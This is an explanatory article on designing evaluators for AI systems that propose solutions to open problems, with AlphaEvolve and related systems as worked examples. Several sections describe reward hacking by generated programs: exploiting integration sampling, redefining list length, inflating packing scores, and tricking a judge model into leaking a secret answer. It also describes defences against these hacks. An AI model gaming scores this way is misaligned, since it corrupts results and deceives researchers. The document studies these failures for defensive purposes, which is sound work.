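# Building evaluators for open-ended problems where AI proposes the solutions

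## What an evaluator does and what makes a problem open-ended

AI systems now propose denser packings, faster algorithms, new molecules, proofs and research hypotheses as solutions to problems that nobody has solved. A system can produce thousands of proposals for one problem, and few of them may be any good. An evaluator is the procedure that scores these proposals, or accepts some and rejects the others. It can be a short computer program, a proof checker, a second language model, a laboratory experiment or a group of human experts. Its quality matters as much as that of the proposals, because an evaluation error can lead people to overlook a good solution or report a bad one as a discovery.

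Each proposed solution is a *candidate*, and the AI system that produces candidates is the *generator*. In a repeating loop, the generator proposes candidates, the evaluator scores them, a selection rule keeps the better ones, and the generator uses those as the starting point for new candidates.

### The loop, with eleven hexagons

In one packing problem, the goal is to fit eleven regular hexagons with sides of length 1, without overlap, into the smallest possible regular hexagon. Two coordinates and an angle specify how each small hexagon is placed, so a candidate solution is a list of 33 numbers.

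The evaluator has to check that no two small hexagons overlap and that all eleven lie inside the large one. If either test fails, it discards the candidate. Otherwise it measures the outer side L and returns −L, so that a shorter side gives a higher score. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) uses this score. To test for overlap, the evaluator in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which tackles the same problem, uses the separating axis theorem: two convex shapes are apart exactly when their shadows on some line do not overlap. For a pair of hexagons, it is enough to try the lines at right angles to their sides, which have at most six directions. Eleven hexagons make 55 pairs, so the test needs at most 330 comparisons, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second.

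The starting candidate in *DeltaEvolve* is a grid inside an outer hexagon of side 8, which is valid but wastes space. Suppose the generator makes fifty variations on it by shifting and turning the pieces. Thirty contain overlaps, so the loop discards them. The other twenty need outer hexagons with sides between 7.1 and 8.3. The loop keeps the five with the smallest sides, and the generator makes the next fifty variations from those. Over successive rounds, the side falls towards 4. In practice, the generator is often a language model, and the candidates are programs that compute an arrangement.

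The results of Kravatskiy and colleagues give a reason to keep five candidates and not just the leader. The best arrangement from an earlier AI system had a side of 3.9301. Their own search found an arrangement with a quite different structure and a side of 3.9269, and another with a side of 3.9245 that resembled the older, seemingly worse arrangement. A loop that kept only the leader might well have dropped the family of arrangements that included the best one.

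Nobody has proved how small the side can be. Area alone rules out anything below √11, about 3.317. The trade magazine R&D World credits the geometer Maurizio Morandi with reaching 3.943 in 2015. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported 3.931, found by the Google DeepMind system of the same name, in which language models write and rewrite programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), Johann Schellhorn then noticed that this packing was not quite symmetric and refined it by hand. Off-the-shelf optimisation software with no language model later reached 3.9249. The current entry in *Hexagons in Hexagons*, Erich Friedman's record list, is 3.9245, described there as the smallest known hexagon, not the smallest possible. The same evaluator can rank all of these packings, because the score depends only on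 the arrangement and not on who or what found it.

The loop is much older than language models. In genetic programming, researchers kept a pool of programs and changed them using handwritten rules for mutation and crossover. Novikov and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a given field. Google DeepMind researchers replaced them with a language model in FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023. FunSearch evolved one short Python function at a time and found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question about how many points one can choose from a certain finite grid with no three in a line. It used millions of samples from the model, and each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It evolves whole files of code, needs only thousands of samples, and can work with evaluations that last hours.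 Imitators soon followed, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve from 2025 and CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX from early 2026. Google now offers AlphaEvolve through its cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies working code that defines the problem, along with the metrics the system uses to score each new version.

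### Score and true value

The *true value* of a candidate is how good it is for the purpose, regardless of its score. The *signal* is the information the score gives about the true value. It is strong if the score and the true value agree closely, weak if they agree loosely, and absent if there is no score.

The signal for the hexagons is about as strong as signals get, but the evaluator can still accept a bad candidate, which is called a *false positive*. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, explain that optimisation software satisfies its constraints only up to a tolerance, typically one part in a million. Two hexagons can therefore overlap slightly and still pass the test, leaving the outer side a little too short. Before claiming any record, Berthold and colleagues tightened the tolerance a hundredfold, recomputed each arrangement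 in high-precision arithmetic, rescaled the positions until no hexagons overlapped, and measured the outer shape again.

The true value is often impossible or inconvenient to measure, so the evaluator scores a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *DeltaEvolve* combines the tightness of the packing with the program's computing time in its final score. A fast program with a looser packing can therefore outrank a slow one with the record packing. This score suits somebody who wants efficient code but not somebody who wants the smallest hexagon.

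Proxies allow *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. Suppose a programmer replaces the overlap test with a rule that the centres must lie at least √3, about 1.73, apart. That is the correct distance for two hexagons that meet side to side, but two that meet corner to corner need a distance of 2. The loop will soon fill with arrangements that score very well but contain hexagons whose corners cut into each other. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because selection keeps whatever scores well. Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. One source of it was a requirement that has to hold everywhere, such as that a function stay positive. A program that tests such a requirement at a finite set of points can accept candidates that violate it between those points.

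### Picking winners and training the generator

An evaluator can select among finished candidates while the generator stays unchanged, as in AlphaEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's discovery process as running entirely on ready-made models, with no training on the target problem. An evaluator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The same paper cites TTT-Discover as a method that adapts the weights to a single problem, and Kravatskiy and colleagues mention other successors of AlphaEvolve that replace evolution with reinforcement learning.

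Whether an evaluator only picks among candidates or trains the generator matters most when the evaluator is wrong. If it only picks, an error yields a bad winner, which a person can still put through a stricter test, as Berthold and colleagues did with their packings. An error during training makes the generator produce more of whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards, and this change stays in the weights after the run ends. In both cases, *selection pressure* is how hard people filter the candidates, or train the generator, against the score.

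The two jobs also overlap. Novikov and colleagues suggest, as a natural next step, distilling what AlphaEvolve achieves into the next generation of the underlying models. The scores used to select candidates would then also help shape the model that generates later ones.

### What "open-ended" means

A typical AI benchmark works like an exam. Someone has solved the questions in advance, and a grader compares each response with the stored answers and reports the percentage correct. The responses are useful only for measuring the model, because the answers are already known.

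A problem is open-ended, in the sense used here, if at least one of these holds:

- There is no answer key. The hexagon problem qualifies on this count alone, since its goal is perfectly clear.
- Many different answers would be acceptable. A request for a healthy diet has no single correct reply.
- The goal is itself unsettled. People who ask for a better theory of some phenomenon may not agree beforehand on what would make it better.

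AI researcher Jason Wei points out in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are hard to check until someone does work up front. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line. Nobody can prepare an answer key for an unsolved problem, so the preparation has to go into a definition of success that a machine or a person can apply to answers no one has seen yet.

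Wei also notes that overfitting is not a concern when the goal is to solve a single unsolved problem. Exam designers worry that a model has fitted itself to the known questions and will fail on new ones, but a method that solves the unsolved problem is a success even if it works for nothing else. A drawback Wei does not dwell on is that the evaluator is harder to check. Researchers can test an exam's grader on responses already known to be right or wrong. An unsolved problem has no such responses, so they have to test their evaluators on related problems with known answers and hope the results carry over. Georgiev and colleagues included both solved and unsolved problems in their set of 67, and the system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, which is some reassurance about the set-up as a whole.

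### Five properties and three problems

According to Wei, how easily AI can learn a task depends on five properties of the check. The table's definitions come from him, as do the claims that the hexagon problem has all five properties and that a diet takes years to verify. The other entries are judgments, and a nutritionist or a philosopher of science could dispute some of them.

| Property | Eleven hexagons | A new diet | A new scientific theory |
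|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, the shorter side wins | Partly; people weigh long life, body weight and enjoyment differently | Partly; scientists weigh accuracy, simplicity and scope differently |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | No, years | No, and with no fixed end date |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | As far as volunteers and money allow | Hardly; each theory needs its own tests and its own readers |
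| Low noise: the result tracks quality closely | Yes, up to rounding | No; people differ, and they stray from diets | No; early data can favour the wrong theory |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Yes, among valid arrangements | Yes, once a trial settles on one outcome | No common scale |

The last row needs a qualification even for the hexagons. Valid arrangements are easy to rank, but the evaluator treats all invalid ones the same, whether they have one tiny overlap or eleven hexagons piled on top of one another. Kravatskiy and colleagues say that this makes the problem particularly hard for evolutionary search, because a small shift or turn can make a good arrangement invalid. An evaluator can instead score failed attempts by how close they come. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between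 cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the touching ones, presumably because it also registers near misses.

For benchmarks whose answers are simply right or wrong, Wei suggests averaging over enough questions that the percentage correct changes smoothly. This works for an exam but not for a single unsolved conjecture, because there is only one question.

Wei's diet example, "Eat only bison and broccoli", shows how people come to accept proxies. The diet takes a second to propose, but a trial that waits for deaths takes decades, so researchers might measure cholesterol after eight weeks. That is faster and gives them a clear scale, but they then have to ask how well cholesterol at eight weeks predicts the diet's effects over a lifetime. For the theory, it is hard even to name the quantity that a proxy should stand in for.

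### Why a signal can be weak

Tasks that people call hard to verify are mostly hard for different reasons. A check can be slow, expensive, or noisy. Experts may disagree about what counts as success. Or the verdict may rest on judgment that nobody has written down, as when an experienced mathematician finds a question "deep" but cannot give a rule for deciding this.

Sometimes the problem is the candidate solutions, not the evaluator. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models spanning three years were given the same piece of research to reproduce. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. This is one task run by one experimenter, but it is a reason not to conclude that a problem has no signal just because today's candidates all fail.

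*LLM verification* (2025) divides the field differently, into properties whose ground truth is in human judgment, which take little effort to verify, and properties whose ground truth is in the world, which take a lot. This seems right for the clarity of a paragraph, which a few readers can judge in minutes. The division fits research ideas badly. Whether an idea is promising depends on what will happen when somebody tries it, but the only check available today is the opinion of experts, who may disagree.

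Checks whose results everyone would accept, but which take a lot of resources to run, belong in a separate category. The resources required limit how many candidates can be tested, but they don't make the results less trustworthy. AlphaEvolve lets users arrange tests in stages, so that only candidates that pass the less demanding tests go on to the more demanding ones. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Results from a demanding test can also show how far to trust a proxy that takes fewer resources.

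Halving the error from random noise takes four times as many independent measurements. Taking more measurements does not reduce a bias that pushes them all the same way. More money only partly makes up for slow tests. It can pay for testing a thousand diets side by side, but if each test takes ten years, the loop still completes only one round per decade, and its purpose is to make new proposals based on the winners of earlier rounds.

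When experts disagree about the goal, spending more on evaluation gives a more exact answer to a question that some of them think is the wrong one. If the standard is an expert's unwritten judgment, we can pay the expert to review every candidate, but nobody else can tell whether the thousandth was judged by the same standard as the first. Writing the standard down as a list of criteria lets others inspect it, but the list is another proxy.

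## Scoring candidates with a program

If people can define a good solution precisely enough for a computer, a program can apply the same test to every candidate. But the program measures what its author wrote, which may differ from what the author wanted. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system from the hexagon example, uses this approach and has an unusually detailed public record.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

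The user begins with a working program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be crude, with functions that return only a constant. The user also writes a scoring function, usually in Python, that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. Novikov and colleagues give the example of searching for the largest graph (a set of points joined by lines) with some property. The scoring function runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size.

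One round then goes like this:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any background the user supplied, such as equations or a relevant paper.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a piece of code to find and a piece to put in its place. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
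4. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and computes its scores.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, so that later rounds can build on it.

Selection happens in the first step and is deliberately loose. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists the settings of OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of candidates and 30% from the rest. It also keeps five separate populations, and after every 50 new candidates, each population copies its best tenth to its neighbours. This makes it harder for one early high-scoring candidate to dominate the search.

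Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

### Programs that search and programs that generalize

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues mostly used *search mode*, in which each evolved program is a search method. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and its score is the score of that object. A single call to the language model can then start a search through millions of objects. The more obvious approach, evolving a program that outputs a solution directly, yields only one candidate per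 call. It would leave the evaluator idle most of the time, because a model call is slow and scoring often takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Each new search program starts from the best object found so far, and the evaluator scores how much the program improves it. A program's score therefore depends on when it runs. Programs that make big, rough changes tend to do well early on, and programs that fine-tune do well near the end. The final record may come from several programs run in sequence. These programs can be very hard to read, but that is less of a problem because anyone can check the object without understanding them.

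In *generalizer mode*, the program has to solve a problem for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. Ideally, the language model spots a pattern in its own solutions for small n and writes a construction that works for all n. For Kakeya sets (sets in a finite grid-like space that contain a line in every direction), Georgiev and colleagues scored each construction on many large primes. This led to slightly smaller sets than previously known in three, four and five dimensions, and other AI tools then turned one result into a formal proof.

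A score averaged over many problem sizes still measures performance only on the sizes tested. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple construction uses 4,048 tiles, and the true minimum is 2,112. The prompt asked for a program that works for every n × n grid, but the scoring function tested only values of n that are perfect squares (2025 is 45²). AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for perfect squares. One of these programs gave erratic results on the untested sizes, finding the optimum for some but not others.

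### Designing the score

Many mathematical questions have a yes-or-no answer, but a yes-or-no score can't guide a search because it doesn't show which failed candidates are closer to a solution. One of the 67 problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Counting how many of the 21 pairs touch would give a more detailed score, but it would still miss some progress. If a change to the program narrows the gap between two cylinders from 0.3 to 0.1, the count stays the same, so the score gives the loop no basis for keeping the change.

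Georgiev and colleagues used the fact that two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart. For each pair, they squared the difference between 2 and the actual distance, then added up the squares. A perfect arrangement has a total of 0. In the example, the pair's contribution falls from 0.09 to 0.01, so the loop keeps the change. Overlapping cylinders raise the total just as gaps do, so an illegal arrangement can also be a step toward a legal one.

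For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve brought the total down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Earlier work that took months of computing had already shown that a solution exists, but proving that an exact solution lies near AlphaEvolve's result still requires a separate argument. For eight cylinders, the total never fell below 0.003. This agrees with a count of the unknowns, since seven cylinders leave 22 free numbers to satisfy 21 conditions, while eight leave only 26 for 28. Neither the search nor the count proves that eight is impossible. Georgiev and colleagues give no figures comparing the gains from the distance score with those from a count of contacts.

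What should earn partial credit is often much less obvious. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 experiments during three months of access to AlphaEvolve. One wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible (the equivalent of flat sheets in a space of any dimension). The search easily found solutions with n hyperplanes, or n − 1 after a hint, and then got stuck. A member of the AlphaEvolve team thought the reward was too sparse because it didn't show whether a failed attempt was going in the right direction.

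The mathematician asked for partial scores, so that a score of 5.1 would mean six hyperplanes that come close to being five. The natural measure is the share of edges cut, but the mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member then suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

A made-up example shows how the size of the penalty affects the ranking. Suppose each hyperplane adds 1 to a candidate's score, each missed edge adds p, and lower scores are better. A candidate with six hyperplanes that misses nothing scores 6, and one with five that misses two edges scores 5 + 2p. If p is 0.1, the incomplete candidate scores 5.2 and ranks first, and the search will probably fill up with candidates that almost work. If p is 2, it scores 9 and ranks below the complete candidate, but still above a candidate with five hyperplanes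 that misses ten edges, which scores 25. The search then favors the complete candidate while still ranking the better failure above the worse one. But a penalty of 2 isn't always enough. A complete candidate with eight hyperplanes scores 8 and ranks below one with five that misses a single edge, which scores 7. No penalty removes the mathematician's worry, because the best candidate at 99% may be nowhere near any candidate at 100%. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how this problem turned out.

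Georgiev and colleagues handled a similar trade-off in a problem about sets of whole numbers from 1 to N. For any two numbers a and b in the set, ab + 1 must not be divisible by a square larger than 1. Their score is the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that break the rule. The fraction can't exceed 1, and each bad pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score is valid.

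The evaluator can also construct the object itself. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can move around a corner in a corridor. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve propose a path of shifts and turns rather than a shape, because nearly all proposed shapes would get stuck. The evaluator starts with a very large sofa, moves it along the path, and removes every point that leaves the corridor. The remaining shape is guaranteed to fit, and its area is the score. In the classic two-dimensional version, this method came within 0.02% of the largest possible area.

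A designer can also try to block loopholes in advance. One of the 67 problems asks for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Placing points almost on top of one another can make the distances nearly equal without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the points increases the measured error.

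### Results on the 67 problems

The 67 problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and took an average of a few hours each to set up. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Best result from elsewhere | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Unit spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 110 | 112 |
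| Constant for difference bases, sets whose differences cover 1 to n (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, with help |
| Volume of a sofa for a three-dimensional corridor with two turns (more is better) | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| Constant in a Fourier uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3102, unpublished | 0.3216 |
| Constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, proved to be the exact value | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |
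| Convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance | none known | only three others |

Of these results, the grid one is the most striking when compared with human effort. Earlier researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible but failed to find such an arrangement in months of attempts. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, though the team had told it that good arrangements are probably close to symmetric and have most of their points near the edge.

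AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the old value for difference bases until the team showed it code for a known construction, the Singer difference sets. In another case, the team merely mentioned in the prompt that a construction of a certain size was possible, and AlphaEvolve then reached that size, which it had not come close to before. So the scoring function alone doesn't account for the successes. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts in a problem's subject always got better results from the system than other users.

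Failures are harder to interpret. The team looked for counterexamples to several conjectures about polynomials and found none, which could mean that the conjectures are true or that the search was too weak. The exact value of the Hardy–Littlewood constant is known, so in that case we can tell that the search fell short. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. One of them, Adam Zsolt Wagner, also helped build AlphaEvolve, but they report every problem they tried, even briefly, which makes the list more informative than a selection of successes.

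### How programs cheat the score

The first problem the team gave AlphaEvolve was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Mathematicians had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored above the proven limit.

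The team would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width, which are constant on each of a finite number of intervals. The integrals then become finite sums, leaving nothing between the sample points to exploit. The team used this restriction for several related problems and improved the known bounds for them.

Programs can also cheat by exploiting features of the programming language. A participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues reported that one program had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. This doesn't require editing the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve can't do. In Python, an object can carry its own definition of length, and an evaluator that checks the length gets whatever that definition returns. For example, if an evaluator rewards long lists of points with no three in a line, a program could return three points in an object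 that gives its length as a million. The score would be worthless even though the evaluator's code is unchanged and contains no arithmetic error. One fix is to copy the numbers into an ordinary list before measuring anything.

Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments but don't say in what share of the 2,300 experiments it occurred. One participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians learned to start with short runs, look at pictures of the resulting objects, correct the scoring function, and repeat this before launching runs of several days. Several of them later published papers with results from the system. They could contact the developers directly and had no strict limits on computing, so a mathematician working alone would probably find the work harder.

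Ishibashi and colleagues counted how often candidates exploited the evaluator in their system, Vesper. It uses coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and fix their own errors before submitting a candidate. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. A second agent inspected each candidate's code and rejected any exploits. With the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, it rejected 7.8% of candidates in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also look up earlier attempts. With the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, it rejected none.

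Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in an evaluator takes skill, but their evidence comes from two models on one task, with two runs per set-up. The measured cheating rates also depend on the inspecting agent, which may have missed some hacks or mistaken unusual but legitimate programs for hacks.

### Defences and their limits

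**Exact arithmetic.** Computers usually round numbers to about 16 digits, and a search can exploit the rounding. Rational arithmetic avoids this by using exact fractions, but it is slower and can't represent every object. In a problem about points and lines in the plane, Georgiev and colleagues restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts, so that they could test exactly whether a point lies on a line. The restriction also excluded some configurations, possibly including the best one.

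A theorem can sometimes replace exact arithmetic. For the touching spheres in 11 dimensions, the evaluator adds up how far each pair overlaps. Rounding usually keeps this total from reaching exactly zero, but if the total falls below about 10⁻²⁰, the theorem guarantees an exact solution close to the approximate one.

For the Fourier uncertainty problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote two evaluators: a fast one that uses ordinary rounded numbers, which they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions. A sensible way to combine two such checks is to use the fast one during the search and the slow one on the winners. The slow check can lower a claimed result and still leave an improvement. The team estimates the volume of its three-dimensional sofa at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81, which is still above the roughly 1.77 of the older design.

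If the fast check has a serious flaw, the search may spend days on candidates that exploit it, all of which the slow check will then reject. Running the slow check on the leading candidates from time to time during the search helps catch this earlier. Both checks can also share a mistake. If the author has misunderstood the problem, even a check that uses exact fractions will calculate the wrong thing. For one geometric problem, Georgiev and colleagues calculated areas with a standard geometry library and then again from first principles with a dense sample of points, which at least protects against an error in either method.

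Bäuerle and colleagues built an interface in which a language model reads the experiment's set-up before the run and looks for weaknesses that have previously led to reward hacking. The model's prompt lists these patterns, which the AlphaEvolve team collected during development. Users also run the evaluator on a first candidate and check the result before starting a run that makes thousands of model calls. Participants found the critique helpful, and it caught common loopholes early. New hacks still emerged during the runs, as expected, since the list covers only known patterns. Bäuerle and colleagues say that evidence for the effectiveness of tools like this is limited.

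Vesper uses a second agent, the inspector, to keep cheating programs from becoming parents. Without it, the stronger model's top score on the circles exceeded ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the inspector improved this model's results, but their table doesn't support this. When agents couldn't look up earlier attempts, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the inspector. When they could, it was 2.63110 with the inspector and 2.63599 without. The weaker model also did slightly worse with it. Inspection uses part of a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so the agents make fewer candidates. With only two runs each, the small differences could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

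Ishibashi and colleagues threw out every score above 3 after the runs without an inspector. Such a score has to be a hack, because the circles can't cover more than the area of the square, which means their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), about 2.88. A hack that scores 2.7 would still pass this filter. If nobody knows a limit for a problem, scores can't be filtered this way, and an agent that reads the code may be the only automatic way to notice that something is wrong.

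Even when no limit on the score has been proven, earlier results can help identify suspicious scores. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested a range of search systems on CloudCast, a task where the goal is a program that lowers the cost of moving data between cloud providers. Twelve variants of the paper's own system reached an average best score of 0.0098, and changes meant to make the candidates more diverse left the average at 0.0097 or 0.0098. Three well-known systems averaged 0.0095, with much more spread. If a new program suddenly scored twice as high, I would read its code before trusting the score. I would not discard it for the score alone, because a real breakthrough would produce the same jump.

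*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), a study of rewards for AI systems that write software, mainly recommends **rebuilding the tests as the generator improves**. A programmer's tests cover only part of what a user wants, and the user often can't say in advance what the rest is. Training then widens this gap. The model may learn to pass the tests without doing the job, or it may pass them so reliably that good and excellent programs get the same score.

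The study compares four kinds of evaluator for different coding tasks: tests, rubrics, the users themselves, and an automated agent for long tasks. It judges each evaluator's signal by whether it can be produced at scale, matches what the user wants, and stays reliable when a model is optimized against it. The experiments suggest that well-targeted evaluators can suppress reward hacking and improve the finished work, but the study concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves. In an online discussion of the study, one of its authors adds that a hack is also useful because it reveals a part of the user's intent that nobody had stated.

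I think this conclusion is right for software, where the purpose is never fully written down, but too strong for problems where the score is the purpose. An exact test of whether eleven hexagons overlap will work as well for a far stronger generator as it does today. The step functions and the copied list are one-time repairs. For most coding tasks, the tests will always leave out some part of the user's intent, even after repairs.

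Rebuilding the test closes a loophole only after someone has noticed the hack. Old and new scores also aren't comparable, so one has to rescore the stored candidates with the new test, or an old cheat may stay at the top of the database.

### Where scoring programs stop

AlphaEvolve can also score candidates on qualities that are hard to express in code, such as the simplicity of a program. A separate language model grades these qualities, and the system adds the grade to the other scores. But the grading model introduces its own errors and loopholes. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, evolved programs tricked a cheap language model into revealing the answer it was supposed to keep secret.

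The loop also has to run thousands of evaluations without human involvement. Novikov and colleagues describe automated scoring as AlphaEvolve's key advantage but also a limitation, because it rules out tasks that require manual experiments, so they kept to mathematics, computer science and the optimization of computer systems. A chemist could write a program that predicts how well a molecule binds to a protein and let AlphaEvolve optimize the predicted binding, but someone would still have to make the molecule to find out whether it binds.

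## What selection does when the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose the chemist's binding program is right most of the time, accepting 90% of the molecules that bind to the protein and only 5% of those that don't. If only 1% of the proposed molecules bind, about 85% of the ones it accepts still don't bind.

### The share of accepted candidates that are good

The 1% is the *base rate*, the share of good candidates among all those proposed. The 90% is the *detection rate*, the share of good candidates that the evaluator accepts. The 5% is the *false-positive rate*, the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Out of 10,000 molecules, 100 bind and 9,900 don't. The program accepts 90 of the 100 and 495 of the 9,900, so 90 of its 585 accepted molecules are good, or about 15%. In general:

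share of accepted candidates that are good = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, and its result is called the evaluator's *precision*. It is easier to do with odds. The odds that a molecule is good start at 1 to 99. Passing the check multiplies them by 90/5, or 18, to give 18 to 99. Passing a second check with the same rates and independent errors multiplies them by 18 again, to give 324 to 99, so about 77% of the molecules that pass both checks are good.

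| Change to the example | Share of accepted candidates that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Detection rate rises from 90% to 100% | 17% |
| False-positive rate falls from 5% to 1% | 48% |
| Base rate rises from 1% to 10% | 67% |
| Base rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 2% |
| Second check, independent errors | 77% |
| Second check, same errors | 15% |

The detection rate hardly matters here because bad candidates far outnumber good ones. When successes are rare, a stricter evaluator is usually better, even if it also rejects some good candidates.

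### Checks that repeat each other's mistakes

The 77% figure holds only if bad molecules that pass the first check are just as likely as other bad molecules to pass the second. If the second check instead accepts half of the bad molecules that passed the first, 81 good and about 248 bad ones remain, so only 25% are good.

Language models used as judges are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges to pick the better of two responses when the right choice was known. The judges were five small open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), each with two prompts. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. For n judges with average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 3.5 here. This number measures how much information is lost to shared errors, and does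 not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found the same pattern with 32 judges on three sets of questions about what one can infer from a short text. All 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 questions in the three sets. If their errors were independent, the expected number in each set would be far below one. Some of these questions may be hard for everyone, so this doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. Either way, asking a second judge would not have produced the human answer on these questions.

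A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge, which it calls a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The generator can share errors with the evaluator too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge.

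### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Many evaluators return a score instead of a verdict. Suppose each score is the candidate's true value plus an independent error, and the true values and errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfect evaluator would pick the candidate with the highest true value, which is 3.24 on average among 1,000 candidates.

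With the errors added, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so the winner's true value averages half of its score, or 2.29. More generally, the gain from selection is the perfect evaluator's gain multiplied by the correlation between score and true value, which is 0.71 here.

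Reaching 3.24 with this noisy evaluator would take roughly a quarter of a million candidates. Measuring each of the original 1,000 four times and averaging the results would bring the expected value to 2.90 with only 4,000 measurements, if the errors are independent.

The distribution of the errors matters as much as their typical size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, most likely one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. So if the errors have heavy tails and the true values don't, the highest scores come from extreme errors, and the winner's true value is about that of a candidate picked at random.

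A simpler example shows the same effect. Suppose the evaluator has the same normal errors as before, but for one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality, it fails and returns an enormous score. If any candidates get such a score, one of them is selected, and its expected true value is 0.

| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | Normal errors | Normal errors and rare breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
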